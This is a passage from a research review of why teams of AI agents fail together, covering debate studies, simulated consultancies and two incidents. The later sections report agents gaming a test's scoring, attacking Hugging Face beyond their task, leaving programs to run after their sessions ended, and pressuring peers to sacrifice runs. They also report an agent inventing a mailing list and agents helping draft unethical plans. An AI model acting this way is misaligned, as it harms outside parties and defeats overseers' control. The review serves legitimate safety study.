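Copies that revised alone solved 100 of the problems that the debating teams missed. In 56 of those cases, most of the debating team had been right at the start, so a vote before the debate would have succeeded. The discussion, or the extra text that came with it, caused at least these 56 failures, nearly a quarter of the debating teams' total. Neither method solved the other 138 problems, and by subtraction, no copy had been right at the start in about 113 of them.

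However, the model may have the necessary knowledge even when all ten copies first answer incorrectly. On about 60% of the GSM-Hard problems, none of Qwen's ten copies was right in the first round. Yet teams whose copies then revised alone got 61% of the problems right, so the copies corrected many of their shared errors. The first prompt limited reasoning to four lines, which may have caused hasty mistakes. An operator should let each copy check its own work before blaming a gap in training.

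### When no agent starts with the right answer

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, tested three debate procedures on nine models and classified 100 failed debates by hand. They labeled 65 "collective delusion", in which agents reinforce one another's wrong assumptions. In another 17, a right answer came up but the final step did not select it. In the remaining 18, either a correct agent gave way to a wrong consensus or the debate deteriorated through repetition and formatting lapses.

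The label "collective delusion" could apply to both groupthink and shared error, because it describes the agents' discussion and not what each would have answered alone. Suppose three agents all start with the same wrong answer, 12 hours, and spend two rounds endorsing one another's reasoning. They reinforce the mistake, but the discussion changes nobody's answer, so this is shared error. If they instead start with 10, 12 and 16 hours, all wrong, and settle on 12, they have conformed, even though none of them gave up a right answer.

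Cases in which a correct agent gave in to the others have their own category, so in most of the 65, probably no agent was correct to begin with. Those cases are closer to shared error. Mutual endorsement may still have done harm by making the agents less likely to recheck their answers, but only a count of first-round answers could show how often they changed them.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) used a more recent model, GPT-5.5 Chat. Three agents running on it judged whether a set of documents supported a claim. A skeptic was told to look for unsupported details, an advocate to accept fair paraphrases and direct inferences, and a domain expert to check that the evidence covered every name, quantity and part of the claim. The agents judged the claim separately, then read one another's arguments and judged it again.

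Across six sets of claims, the correlation between the advocate's errors and the domain expert's ranged from 0.67 to 0.93. The skeptic's errors were more independent on some sets, where their correlation with the advocate's fell as low as 0.29, but on one set the correlation was 0.98. The agents' second-round arguments mostly stayed close to those in the first round. All the agents had the same documents, so none could introduce a new one, but they could point out details that the others had missed.

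Ji does not specify whether the agents made these errors before or after the exchange, so some of the correlation may come from persuasion. The study also compares the panel with a single agent running on a different model, GPT-5 mini, so it cannot isolate the effect of the debate. In one test on claims from Wikipedia, agents that could see the previous round were right 83.6% of the time, compared with 78.8% for agents that could not, so reading the earlier arguments may have helped there.

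In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Hyeong Kyu Choi, Jerry Zhu and Sharon Li argue that debate alone does not raise expected accuracy. Li, Duan and colleagues summarize the finding as showing that longer interaction need not improve the answer unless the agents have a reliable outside signal or can recognize the truth themselves.

Suppose, for example, that six of ten copies are right, and in each round every copy adopts the answer of a team member picked at random. After one round, each copy has a 60% chance of being right, so the expected number of right answers is still six. If the rounds continue, all ten copies eventually agree, with a 40% chance that they agree on a wrong answer. A majority vote at the start would certainly have been right, so the discussion lowers the team's chance of being right from 100% to 60%, even though the average copy's expected accuracy doesn't change.

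The argument assumes that right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones. This assumption is poor for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, since one copy that finds the solution may convince the rest. The evidence in *M3MAD-Bench* suggests that such gains from debate are usually small. Li, Duan and colleagues compared ordinary debate among three agents with a simple vote among five separate answers from the same model. Averaged over seven text-based tests, the advantage of debate ranged from −0.2 to 1.3 percentage points across the five models.

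### Facts that never come up

Debate can help more when the agents know different things. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested teams of AI agents on HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile puzzles like the ones psychologists had given to people.

In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that West City has well-supplied hotels, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: a dam upstream is about to release water, the river is already just below the bridge to West City, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and a huge fire is blocking the truck. North Hill, which people can also reach by road, is the right choice, but no agent can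 work that out alone.

Across 15 models, teams chose the right option 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. The best team, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, 31 points below that model's score alone with all the facts. On three of the tasks, people with all the facts were right 60.4% of the time, compared with 38.5% for groups of people who had to pool their facts. GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts (73.3%) but worse when its copies had to pool them (23.3%).

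This failure does not fit neatly under either cause. It counts as shared error by the separate-answer baseline, as it does among people, but the model's training did not cause the mistake, since one copy with all the facts usually gets the answer right. The discussion often shows signs of conformity too. Agents in the weaker teams agreed with one another before the private facts had come up, but none of them had a right answer to give up.

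The problem was worse in larger teams. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 points in teams of three and by less than one point in teams of seven, although the two sizes worked on different tasks. Adding agents to bring in more information can therefore fail even if each agent has something new to contribute.

Li, Naito and Shirado kept a computer-generated task only if GPT-4.1 usually solved it with all the facts and usually failed with only one agent's share of them. The low scores before discussion therefore come from this selection, and the informative result is how little the agents gained by talking.

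### Remedies as tests of cause

In a 2026 Gradient Institute report, Reid and colleagues treat agreement on a wrong conclusion as one failure, "false consensus", with two causes. In the structural pathway, an organization relies on several agents to check one another, but they share a base model, training or prompts, so they make the same errors. In the dynamic pathway, agents move towards what the others seem to think, and each agent that moves makes the next more likely to follow. These pathways correspond roughly to the shared-error and conformity routes.

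Reid and colleagues recommend using different models and different prompts to address the structural pathway. Several of their other controls address the dynamic pathway. An operator can collect votes blind, vary the order in which agents contribute, or shorten the history they read. Prompts can also introduce a dissenting peer, condense the discussion so that the majority's answer appears less often, or tell each agent to reconsider its position. If this pairing of controls with pathways is right, an operator can learn what went wrong by trying the controls one at a time. The experiments partly support the pairing, but several controls had effects that it does not predict.

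A blind vote, taken before the agents see each other's answers, stops bad arguments from changing right answers, but it also stops good arguments from correcting wrong ones. For Ministral on GSM-Hard, a vote on the first answers was right 27.7% of the time, compared with 20.7% for a vote after debate, so a blind vote would have helped. On MMLU-Hard, teams running on Qwen3-8B, a small model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, improved from 86% accuracy in the first round to 90% after debate, so a blind vote would have hurt them.

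Changing the speaking order tests for influence more directly, since an error that every agent would make alone should not depend on who speaks first. Ji tried all six orders of the skeptic, advocate and domain expert. On a set of scientific claims, the panel's accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2%, and the first speaker tended to pull the others towards the verdict its role favoured. On the other five sets, accuracy varied by at most four points, which may be ordinary variation between runs.

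**A dissenting peer.** Li, Naito and Shirado instructed one agent in each team of four to take an adversarial stance. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, apparently by preventing the agents from settling on an answer too early. But it reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. Those teams had been pooling their facts well, and the objections mainly disrupted this.

One of the procedures in *M3MAD-Bench* also requires an agent to contradict another. On the text-based tests, it was less accurate on average than a single agent for all five models. Accuracy fell from 51.0% to 38.2% with Llama 3.1 8B, and from 66.2% to 60.1% with GPT-4o mini. As in studies of people, instructed dissent is a poor substitute for real disagreement. It can bring out a fact or doubt that some agent already has, but if all the agents are right, it only gives them a reason to abandon the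 correct answer.

**Role prompts.** Giving copies different instructions is the easiest way to make them differ, so Ji tested whether better wording would reduce the panel's errors. An automated procedure rewrote the roles in seven ways, and Ji tested the original and all seven rewrites on 120 new claims. The best rewrite corrected seven errors, all on claims where the original panel had abstained, and added none. The improvement could be due to chance because Ji compared seven rewrites.

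The panel got 49 of the 120 claims wrong under every version. In 40 of these, it judged the claim unsupported when the official answer said the documents supported it. These errors suggest that new roles did not change how the model read the evidence. They do not prove a gap in its training, because the documents and the voting rule also stayed the same, and Ji had converted several kinds of official labels into yes or no.

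Another version of this remedy assigns each agent a different method of reasoning. In *M3MAD-Bench*, it did worse than ordinary debate for all five models on text but slightly better for all five on questions with images. Different methods may help copies notice different parts of a picture, while a short text has fewer details that a copy could overlook.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested teams that combined five copies of one model with five of another. On GSM-Hard, debate between Llama and Ministral reached 62.0%, compared with 39.3% for Llama alone and 20.7% for Ministral alone. The same combination scored 48.0% on MMLU-Hard, where Ministral alone had reached 62.0%. Combining Qwen with Llama gave 33.7% on GSM-Hard, compared with 58.8% for Qwen alone. Each mixed team had only one run of 100 questions per test.

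The larger comparison in *M3MAD-Bench* shows a similar pattern. In six comparisons, mixed teams beat the best single-model team once, tied with it once and did worse four times, but they beat the worst single-model team all six times. Mixing models can therefore be a reasonable precaution for an operator who does not know which model suits a task.

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, report a stronger benefit. They replaced one of three copies of Llama 3.1 70B with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and had the team debate hard mathematics problems. Of the answers that agents changed after the first round, 89% ended up wrong without the replacement and 35% with it. For teams running on GPT-4.1, the same replacement reduced this share from 73.6% to 58.8%.

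In the Llama teams, the improvement came entirely from extra corrections. Changes to the right answer rose from 1.3% to 27.3% of all opportunities to revise, while changes that ended in a wrong answer also rose, from 11.0% to 14.8%. The added model gave the others right answers to adopt but did not stop them from adopting wrong ones. It is also newer and probably better at mathematics, and the figures may include its own revisions, so the result is better evidence for adding a more capable member than for diversity itself. Conformity can help in this situation, because copies that readily follow their peers will also follow a peer that is right.

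The largest improvement came when Li, Naito and Shirado put all of each agent's facts into its first message. On 18 HiddenBench tasks, this raised accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could combine the facts easily once they had them. Telling copies of GPT-4.1 to share everything was much less effective, and on three tasks they reached only 46.7% accuracy.

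A milder procedure also helped. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarized the best evidence and voted. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose to 72.7%. The size of the gains is uncertain, because GPT-4.1's starting score was far below the 32.1% it had averaged on the benchmark's four-agent tasks. The 18 tasks may have been unusually hard, or they may have been run differently.

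These facts were new to most of the copies but not to the team as a whole. None of the experiments in this section gave a debating team a document or test result from outside, which the hospital reviewers without doubts would have needed. Reid and colleagues recommend regularly checking agents' beliefs against an outside source. They list this as a control for another failure, in which a team's shared understanding gradually drifts from the facts, but it could also help when every available model shares the same false belief.

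### From small models to frontier models

Most of the debate experiments used models that were far behind the best systems by the autumn of 2026. Bertalanič and Fortuna expect copying among agents to get worse as models get larger. In a test on 100 GSM-Hard problems, debate among copies of Qwen2.5-32B produced 96.5% agreement but only 58.6% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for copies that revised alone. No team changed its answer between the second round and the third, and the copies lost no right answers in the last round. The larger model's problem was settling early rather than continuing to abandon right answers.

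Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length, changed only 2% to 6% of its answers in each round, and changes from right to wrong never exceeded 1%. Its copies' failures were also far more alike than Ministral's. On GSM-Hard, the first-round vote was wrong on 27 of 100 problems, and on 25 of these none of the ten copies was right. In about half of Ministral's failures, no copy had been right at the start. Some of the 25 problems may be faulty, because changing the numbers in a problem automatically can make it absurd. Qwen3-8B is also only one small model. But the result fits Tan and colleagues' finding that as models improved, a growing share of their errors were ones that more copies cannot correct.

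Conformity may therefore cause failure less often as models improve, at least on questions that a copy can check for itself. It is less likely to disappear on close questions, where even the 2026 models in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiments moved towards their peers. Ji's panel, which also used a 2026 model, made correlated errors, so its results give no reason to expect shared error to disappear either.

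Models that do well alone can still fail to pool their facts in a team. In HiddenBench, which included leading models from 2025, a version of GPT-5 that does minimal reasoning did 75 points worse in a team than alone with all the facts. The Gemini models did better, and later models may have improved further.

These rates don't carry over to other models, so the 70% of right answers that copies of Ministral abandoned on one test is not an estimate for copies of a current frontier model. An operator can repeat the comparison on any model by recording what its copies answer at first, after revising alone, and after reading their peers' responses.

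## Simulated firms and AI agents at work

In a debate, every copy answers the same question, so an experimenter can compare its first answer with its last. A team at work usually divides a job into parts, exchanges files and messages, and has one member combine the results. Such a team can produce a plan that no member would have proposed alone, which makes both conformity and shared error harder to recognize.

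### A simulated consultancy and a software team

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve tasks to teams of AI copies and to a single copy of the same model. In each task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one.

Ten of the tasks went to a simulated consultancy, where managers, specialists and interns emailed one another about a client's request until a communication director wrote the proposal. The researchers based each request on an enforcement action by an American federal agency. In one request, a bank wants to earn more from consumer loans and mentions that its most profitable customers often include poorer households and minority communities who extend their loans or pay late fees. The other two tasks went to a software team, where a project manager divided the work among programmers. One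 was to recommend news articles that would attract many views, from a collection in which the researchers had given false stories more views on average. The other was to decide, on a tight budget, which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single copies on the business goals and worse on ethics. On the lending task, a single copy refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed helping customers manage their finances. AI graders gave it 2 out of 7 for business and 7 out of 7 for ethics. A team instead proposed to look for customers in low-income postcodes, sell them loans designed for refinancing, and keep paperwork to defend this to regulators. It scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

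Single copies refused more often than teams, and a refusal received the highest ethics score. But about 78% of the ethics gap in the consultancy remained when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams, and they judged the teams' proposals less ethical than the single copies' (0.38 against 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1).

The gain in business scores is harder to interpret. The graders marked a proposal down if it addressed a more ethical problem instead of the client's, and in the news task false stories attracted more views by design. A team that ignored ethics would therefore have scored better for business without being more capable. The results are clearer evidence that teams gave less weight to the ethical constraint than that they did better work.

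The size of the gap depended mainly on the model and the task. Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had evaluated specifically for safety as an agent. The table shows the teams' average ethics score minus the single copies' average, with both scored from 0 to 1 as before.

| Setting | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
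| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap in two of the settings, although its consultancy teams still wrote an occasional proposal with a very low ethics score. In the news task, single copies and teams improved by the same amount. Team structure mattered much less. Shen and colleagues tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and various hierarchies and lines of communication, and found that these differences had less effect than the share of agents told to ignore ethics.

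### Whether either route explains the gap

Shared error cannot explain the results for Opus 4.1, because a single copy usually handled the ethical problem better than a team did. It is a much better explanation for the results of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, another model in the study. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, so its teams seem to have repeated a mistake that each copy would have made anyway. The graders used Anthropic's published principles, which OpenAI did not train its models to follow, but a second grader based on OpenAI's own principles also found little difference between GPT-4.1 teams and single copies in most scenarios.

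The Opus 4.1 teams showed some signs of conformity. In one run of the news task, a programmer devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced method itself, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. In the consultancy, when one agent proposed something unethical, others tended to add warnings to the plan instead of rejecting it. Shen and colleagues think that agents trained to be helpful extend this helpfulness to one another. James Zou similarly found that agent teams look for a compromise even when every member knows which of them is the expert, according to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*.

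But agents in the consultancy who objected did not necessarily give way. They emailed their concerns to the others, who ignored them and then left them out of later emails, so the team lost the objection even though the objectors had not changed their minds. This resembles the effect of Janis's mindguards, but nothing suggests that the agents who ignored them were protecting anyone's confidence. An agent whose job is to project loan revenue may just have had no use for an email about discrimination.

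The division of work explains more of the gap between teams and single copies than either groupthink or shared blind spots. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow ones, such as searching the web, did their tasks without considering ethics. In one software run, an agent wrote documentation that promised to minimize misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the articles most likely to be false at the top. That order would suit a list of articles to fact-check, but in recommendations it promotes misinformation. Neither agent saw the other's work. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single copy.

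That team's failure resembles a hidden profile, in which a team fails because nobody has all the relevant information. It could have happened without any member believing the result was acceptable, so it is neither groupthink nor a blind spot in the model's training. Better communication should help in such cases, but having a reviewer did not, because reviewers mostly ran the existing tests and approved the work.

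The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from reading the agents' messages. The comparison of team structures adds a little support. If conformity caused the gap, agents who heard from more colleagues would probably have done worse, but the number of connections hardly mattered. A more direct test would keep the division of labour but give every agent the client's full request. An operator could also show the finished plan to each agent separately. If every agent objects, the agents had the necessary judgement and the team lost it by dividing the work.

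### The contact list that never existed

Agents can also go wrong together because one of them makes something up. The research group AI Digest runs the AI Village, where AI agents pursue goals in public view. According to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the group set 16 goals for 19 leading models between April and December of that year. Each agent had its own computer, and they shared a group chat and online documents.

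One goal was to organize an event, which four agents planned to hold in a San Francisco park. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's model o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with a name ending in "Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then tried to recover the supposedly lost contacts, and they kept searching after people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. AI Digest's timeline says that o3 also reported digital fingerprints, which a program computes from a file's contents, for files that were not there.

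According to the recap, the search lasted four days, while according to AI Village's review of the year, o3 derailed the project for eight hours. The two figures agree if the agents worked about two hours a day.

Conformity explains part of this, in a weak sense. The other agents accepted a colleague's claim as evidence, which is informational influence, but they had no earlier opinion to give up. A clearer case would need an agent that first doubted the list and then gave way. Shared error does not explain it, since only o3 invented the list and the others were unlikely to invent the same one. The first step was a misunderstanding, in which Sonnet created a file it was supposed to find. The file was empty, but its name then seemed to confirm the claim.

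The mistake lasted because the agents saved it in their memories. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* explains that the other agents take such claims at face value and save them as facts. Each agent could then find the list in its own notes and hear about it from three colleagues. These looked like four independent records, but all four came from a single message from o3. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, describes the general problem in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. When agents repeatedly summarize their memories, the next agent inherits only the conclusion, without the reasons for it.

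The agents also did not drop the list when people told them it was fictional, apparently because they relied more on their notes than on the corrections. If a trained habit of agreeing with people had been the main influence on them, they should have dropped it as soon as they were corrected.

Using models from different developers did not prevent the mistake, because the other agents began looking for the list without first judging whether it existed. Any one agent, whichever company had trained it, could have settled the matter by opening the file, asking who had made it, and treating an empty file as a reason for doubt. AI Digest reports that models from late 2025 were generally much more effective than those that invented contact lists in the spring, so newer agents may check such things more often. A single memorable failure also does not show how common the problem was.

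### Hundreds of copies with a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation made contact with one another and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied how the agents behaved as a group. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

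About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the peak, over 90% joined the attack. That figure counts only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some may have joined only briefly. About 95% of the agents ran on one OpenAI research model and the rest on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had set them up as an organization, but they soon worked like one. Some agents assigned tasks to others, and the busiest coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

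The agents were taking a cybersecurity test. The test's creators say about 30% to 40% of its programs cannot be broken into in the required way, which left many agents with impossible tasks. They looked for a way to trick the scoring instead, and this led to the attack. The investigators used an AI model to classify the reasons expressed by 100 agents who joined the attack during its busiest hour, based on the agents' written reasoning.

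| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scoring or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work, or the agents had divided it up | 25 |
| To reset the program the agent was supposed to break into | 25 |
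| To help peers or strengthen the collective | 21 |

An agent could have several reasons, and the average was 3.7. Two of the categories refer directly to other agents, and between 25 and 46 of the 100 agents gave a reason in at least one of them, depending on how much the two overlap. The board may also have influenced the other reasons, because agents used it to discuss how the scoring might work.

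**A false belief.** The board's members believed that a strict scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents worked for days to get around this check, but as Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI didn't use one, so the agents already had answers that would have passed. Agents got the idea from a paper about the test, and newcomers could also hear it from the board. Both routes may have contributed, since copies that read the same paper could have drawn the same wrong conclusion independently.

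The same agents corrected one another on other subjects. When some claimed to have found a pattern in how their working environments restarted, others reported restarts that did not fit. Anyone could check such a prediction within hours, but the belief about the scorer was much harder to test because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer.

**Pressure and the "collective".** Agents often wrote about their "peers" and the "collective", and some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the others. Recruiting agents looked for volunteers with little working time left and pressed them to run experiments that could end their runs. One agent promised to run one, reasoning, "We should obey collective", then tried to delay. A recruiter told it that the result "saves hundreds" and asked it to "please honor commit". The agent reluctantly decided to go ahead, but the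 investigators are not sure that it did. Another agent hesitated because it still had a lot of time left, but agreed after others urged it to sacrifice its run.

These two agents come closest to conformity as experiments measure it, because their intentions changed after they read their peers' messages. The word "collective" may have contributed, since controlled tests show that even a meaningless group label can affect whom a model follows. But both agents also believed they had already ruined their chances of passing, so they thought they had little to lose.

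The investigators describe one agent that recognized the attack as malicious and stayed out, and another that avoided the most damaging actions on ethical grounds but carried on with the rest. In a third case, an agent asked the board for consent before emailing a researcher to request data. Another agent vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent did not send it. A single objection was enough, perhaps because the proposing agent had asked for objections. In the simulated consultancy, by contrast, objectors wrote to colleagues who were busy with something else.

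Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them. The doubts do not fit Janis's picture of a group that comes to believe in its own morality. None of the agents alerted a person, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. Some reported problems to the board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

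### Two readings of the incident

Either encouragement from their peers changed how the agents behaved, or the agents would have behaved much the same without it because they were copies with the same dispositions facing the same impossible tasks.

The timing is evidence for peer influence. Participation rose quickly from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that an important step of the attack worked. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join, and those that reached the board during this period joined almost at once. Import AI (2026) describes a similar spread in a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on mathematics problems. Some agents learned to cheat, cheating suddenly spread to others, and still others tried to counter it but lacked the means.

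Other observations support common dispositions as an explanation. Many agents with impossible tasks were already looking for a way to cheat before they found the board. The founder of the main board did not know that agents had set up a less popular one about five hours earlier. Two agents apparently invented personal mailboxes independently, a few hours apart. Agents also understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks share so much context. In September 2026, researchers revealed that OpenAI agents on a web research test had also spent weeks exchanging messages through public wikis (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*).

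Apparent independence can be misleading, though. The first message from the founder of the main board inspired many agents to start messaging, but the founder thought they had discovered it on their own at the same time.

The rapid rise in participation is also weaker evidence for peer influence than it seems. When a town opens a new bridge, hundreds of drivers start using it within a day because they already wanted to cross the river, not because they are conforming to one another. Similarly, the copies may already have shared a goal and started using a working method once one agent published it. They would still have depended on a peer for the method, but not for the willingness to use it. One agent's explanation for continuing, "task impossible, peers doing it," is consistent with either peer influence or a shared goal.

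The readings may also be compatible, because copies can share a disposition to go along with their peers. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases. If that training is the cause, the copies would all be similarly ready to follow, and their actions would depend heavily on what the first few agents proposed.

The investigation could not determine which reading was correct because it had no comparison group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the main set of transcripts covered only those that had used the board. Nobody has published how many of the others attacked an outside company while working alone. Even that number would need careful interpretation, because the agents that found the board were often already looking for a way to cheat.

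A better comparison would start copies of the same model from the moment before they heard of the attack. Some would learn only that a method existed, some would also see that hundreds of peers were using it, and some would learn neither. If the first two groups joined the attack equally often, seeing peers use the method would have had no effect beyond that of knowing it existed. The investigators could not run this test because OpenAI had deactivated the main model and closed it to researchers after the incident.

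### What written reasoning can show about motive

Without such a test, most evidence about the agents' motives comes from their chains of thought. There is some reason to take these seriously, because deliberate disguise seems unlikely, at least on a large scale. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, but a search for agents planning to disguise their reasoning found none. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were even recorded. OpenAI also tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the model was less likely to learn to make them look good.

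Some agents' actions also match what they wrote. Before submitting their answers, several left behind programs that would send information about the scoring to the board after the agents had stopped running. They wrote that this would help others and not them, and it is hard to see what they could have gained. But the agent that first proposed the idea removed its own program minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to the board.

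An agent's stated reasons can be honest but incomplete. Agents gave 3.7 reasons each on average, and the transcripts do not show which reason made the difference, or whether an agent would have joined without any of them. A model may also write a plausible justification for a choice that has another cause. Asch's students underestimated how often they had given in, and a model may likewise fail to mention that its peers influenced it. The count of 21 agents that wrote about helping peers therefore does not measure how many the group influenced. Soffer and colleagues avoided this problem by counting changed answers instead of stated reasons.

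The absence of a reason from an agent's text is even weaker evidence. Agents seldom wrote about hiding from people or alerting them. Perhaps neither occurred to them, or perhaps such thoughts affected their choices without appearing in the text.

The investigation itself adds uncertainty. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They could not rule out that it misled them. They also did not have time to check the classification of the 100 agents' reasons in detail. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, so GPT-5.6 Sol may well have been too charitable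 to the agents.

OpenAI limited the report to thirty word-for-word excerpts of reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased the rest, sometimes without being sure what the agent had meant. Their records of who took part are more complete. They could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to a likely author among the transcripts.
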